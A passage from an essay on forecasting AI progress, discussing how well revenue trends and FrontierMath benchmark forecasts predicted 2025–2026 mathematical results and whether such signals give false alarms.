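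There was also a boom in money. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at $30.4 billion at the end of 2025. Anyone who had learned from the neural network revivals that booms precede failures would have applied a ratio of 0.4 and lowered the forecast from 7% to about 3%, which is a good reason to have dropped that signal.

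### What Todd's scoring adds

Todd forecast in the second half of 2025 that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It passed 32% within months and reached 94% by September 2026. One reason he gives for the mistake is that it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the fast and slow trends. Another is that he did not realize that a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%.

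Yet forecasts of the benchmark one year ahead could be accurate. Epoch AI reports that 421 people forecast the score for the end of 2025, and their median forecast, 40%, was almost exactly right. Many of them worked in AI and expected rapid progress, and the best score had already jumped from 2% to 24% around the time of the survey.

As with other short trends, the forecast here depends on the starting point. One can extend FrontierMath scores by assuming that the odds of solving a problem grow by a constant factor each month. The trend from 2% in November 2024 to the end of 2025 then gives a score of about 85% by September 2026, while the trend from 24% at the beginning of 2025 gives only about 54%. Both are well above Todd's 32% and below the actual 94%, but a forecaster would have had little reason to prefer one starting point to the other.

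Todd's larger error was misjudging what the benchmark meant, because he had expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. Vision researchers similarly doubted whether AlexNet's success would carry over to other tasks. In both cases, success carried over faster than most of them expected.

It did not carry over evenly, though. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes OpenAI's release that October of 372 results from about 4,000 open problems it had given to a model. About 63% of the results were full solutions, or roughly 6% of the problems attempted. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems the same 68 open problems, chosen for interest and difficulty, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra, which had scored 97.6% on Tier 4, solved two, and the other four solved none.

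The mathematics check is therefore encouraging but fairly easy to pass. Mathematics is an obvious case to choose in late 2026 because the surge succeeded, so hindsight influenced the choice even though the signals came from elsewhere. Mathematics is also another success for deep learning rather than for an independent kind of technology, and its answers are unusually easy for computers to check.

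Above all, we can't tell from one success how often the signals give false alarms. To estimate that, we would need to find fields where the same signals were present and little happened. The wider economy may be one. AI companies' revenue and their models' scores on programming tests both rose sharply up to 2026, but Todd notes there had been no large effects on GDP or employment. A forecaster who took those signals as a warning of rapid economic change would so far have been wrong.
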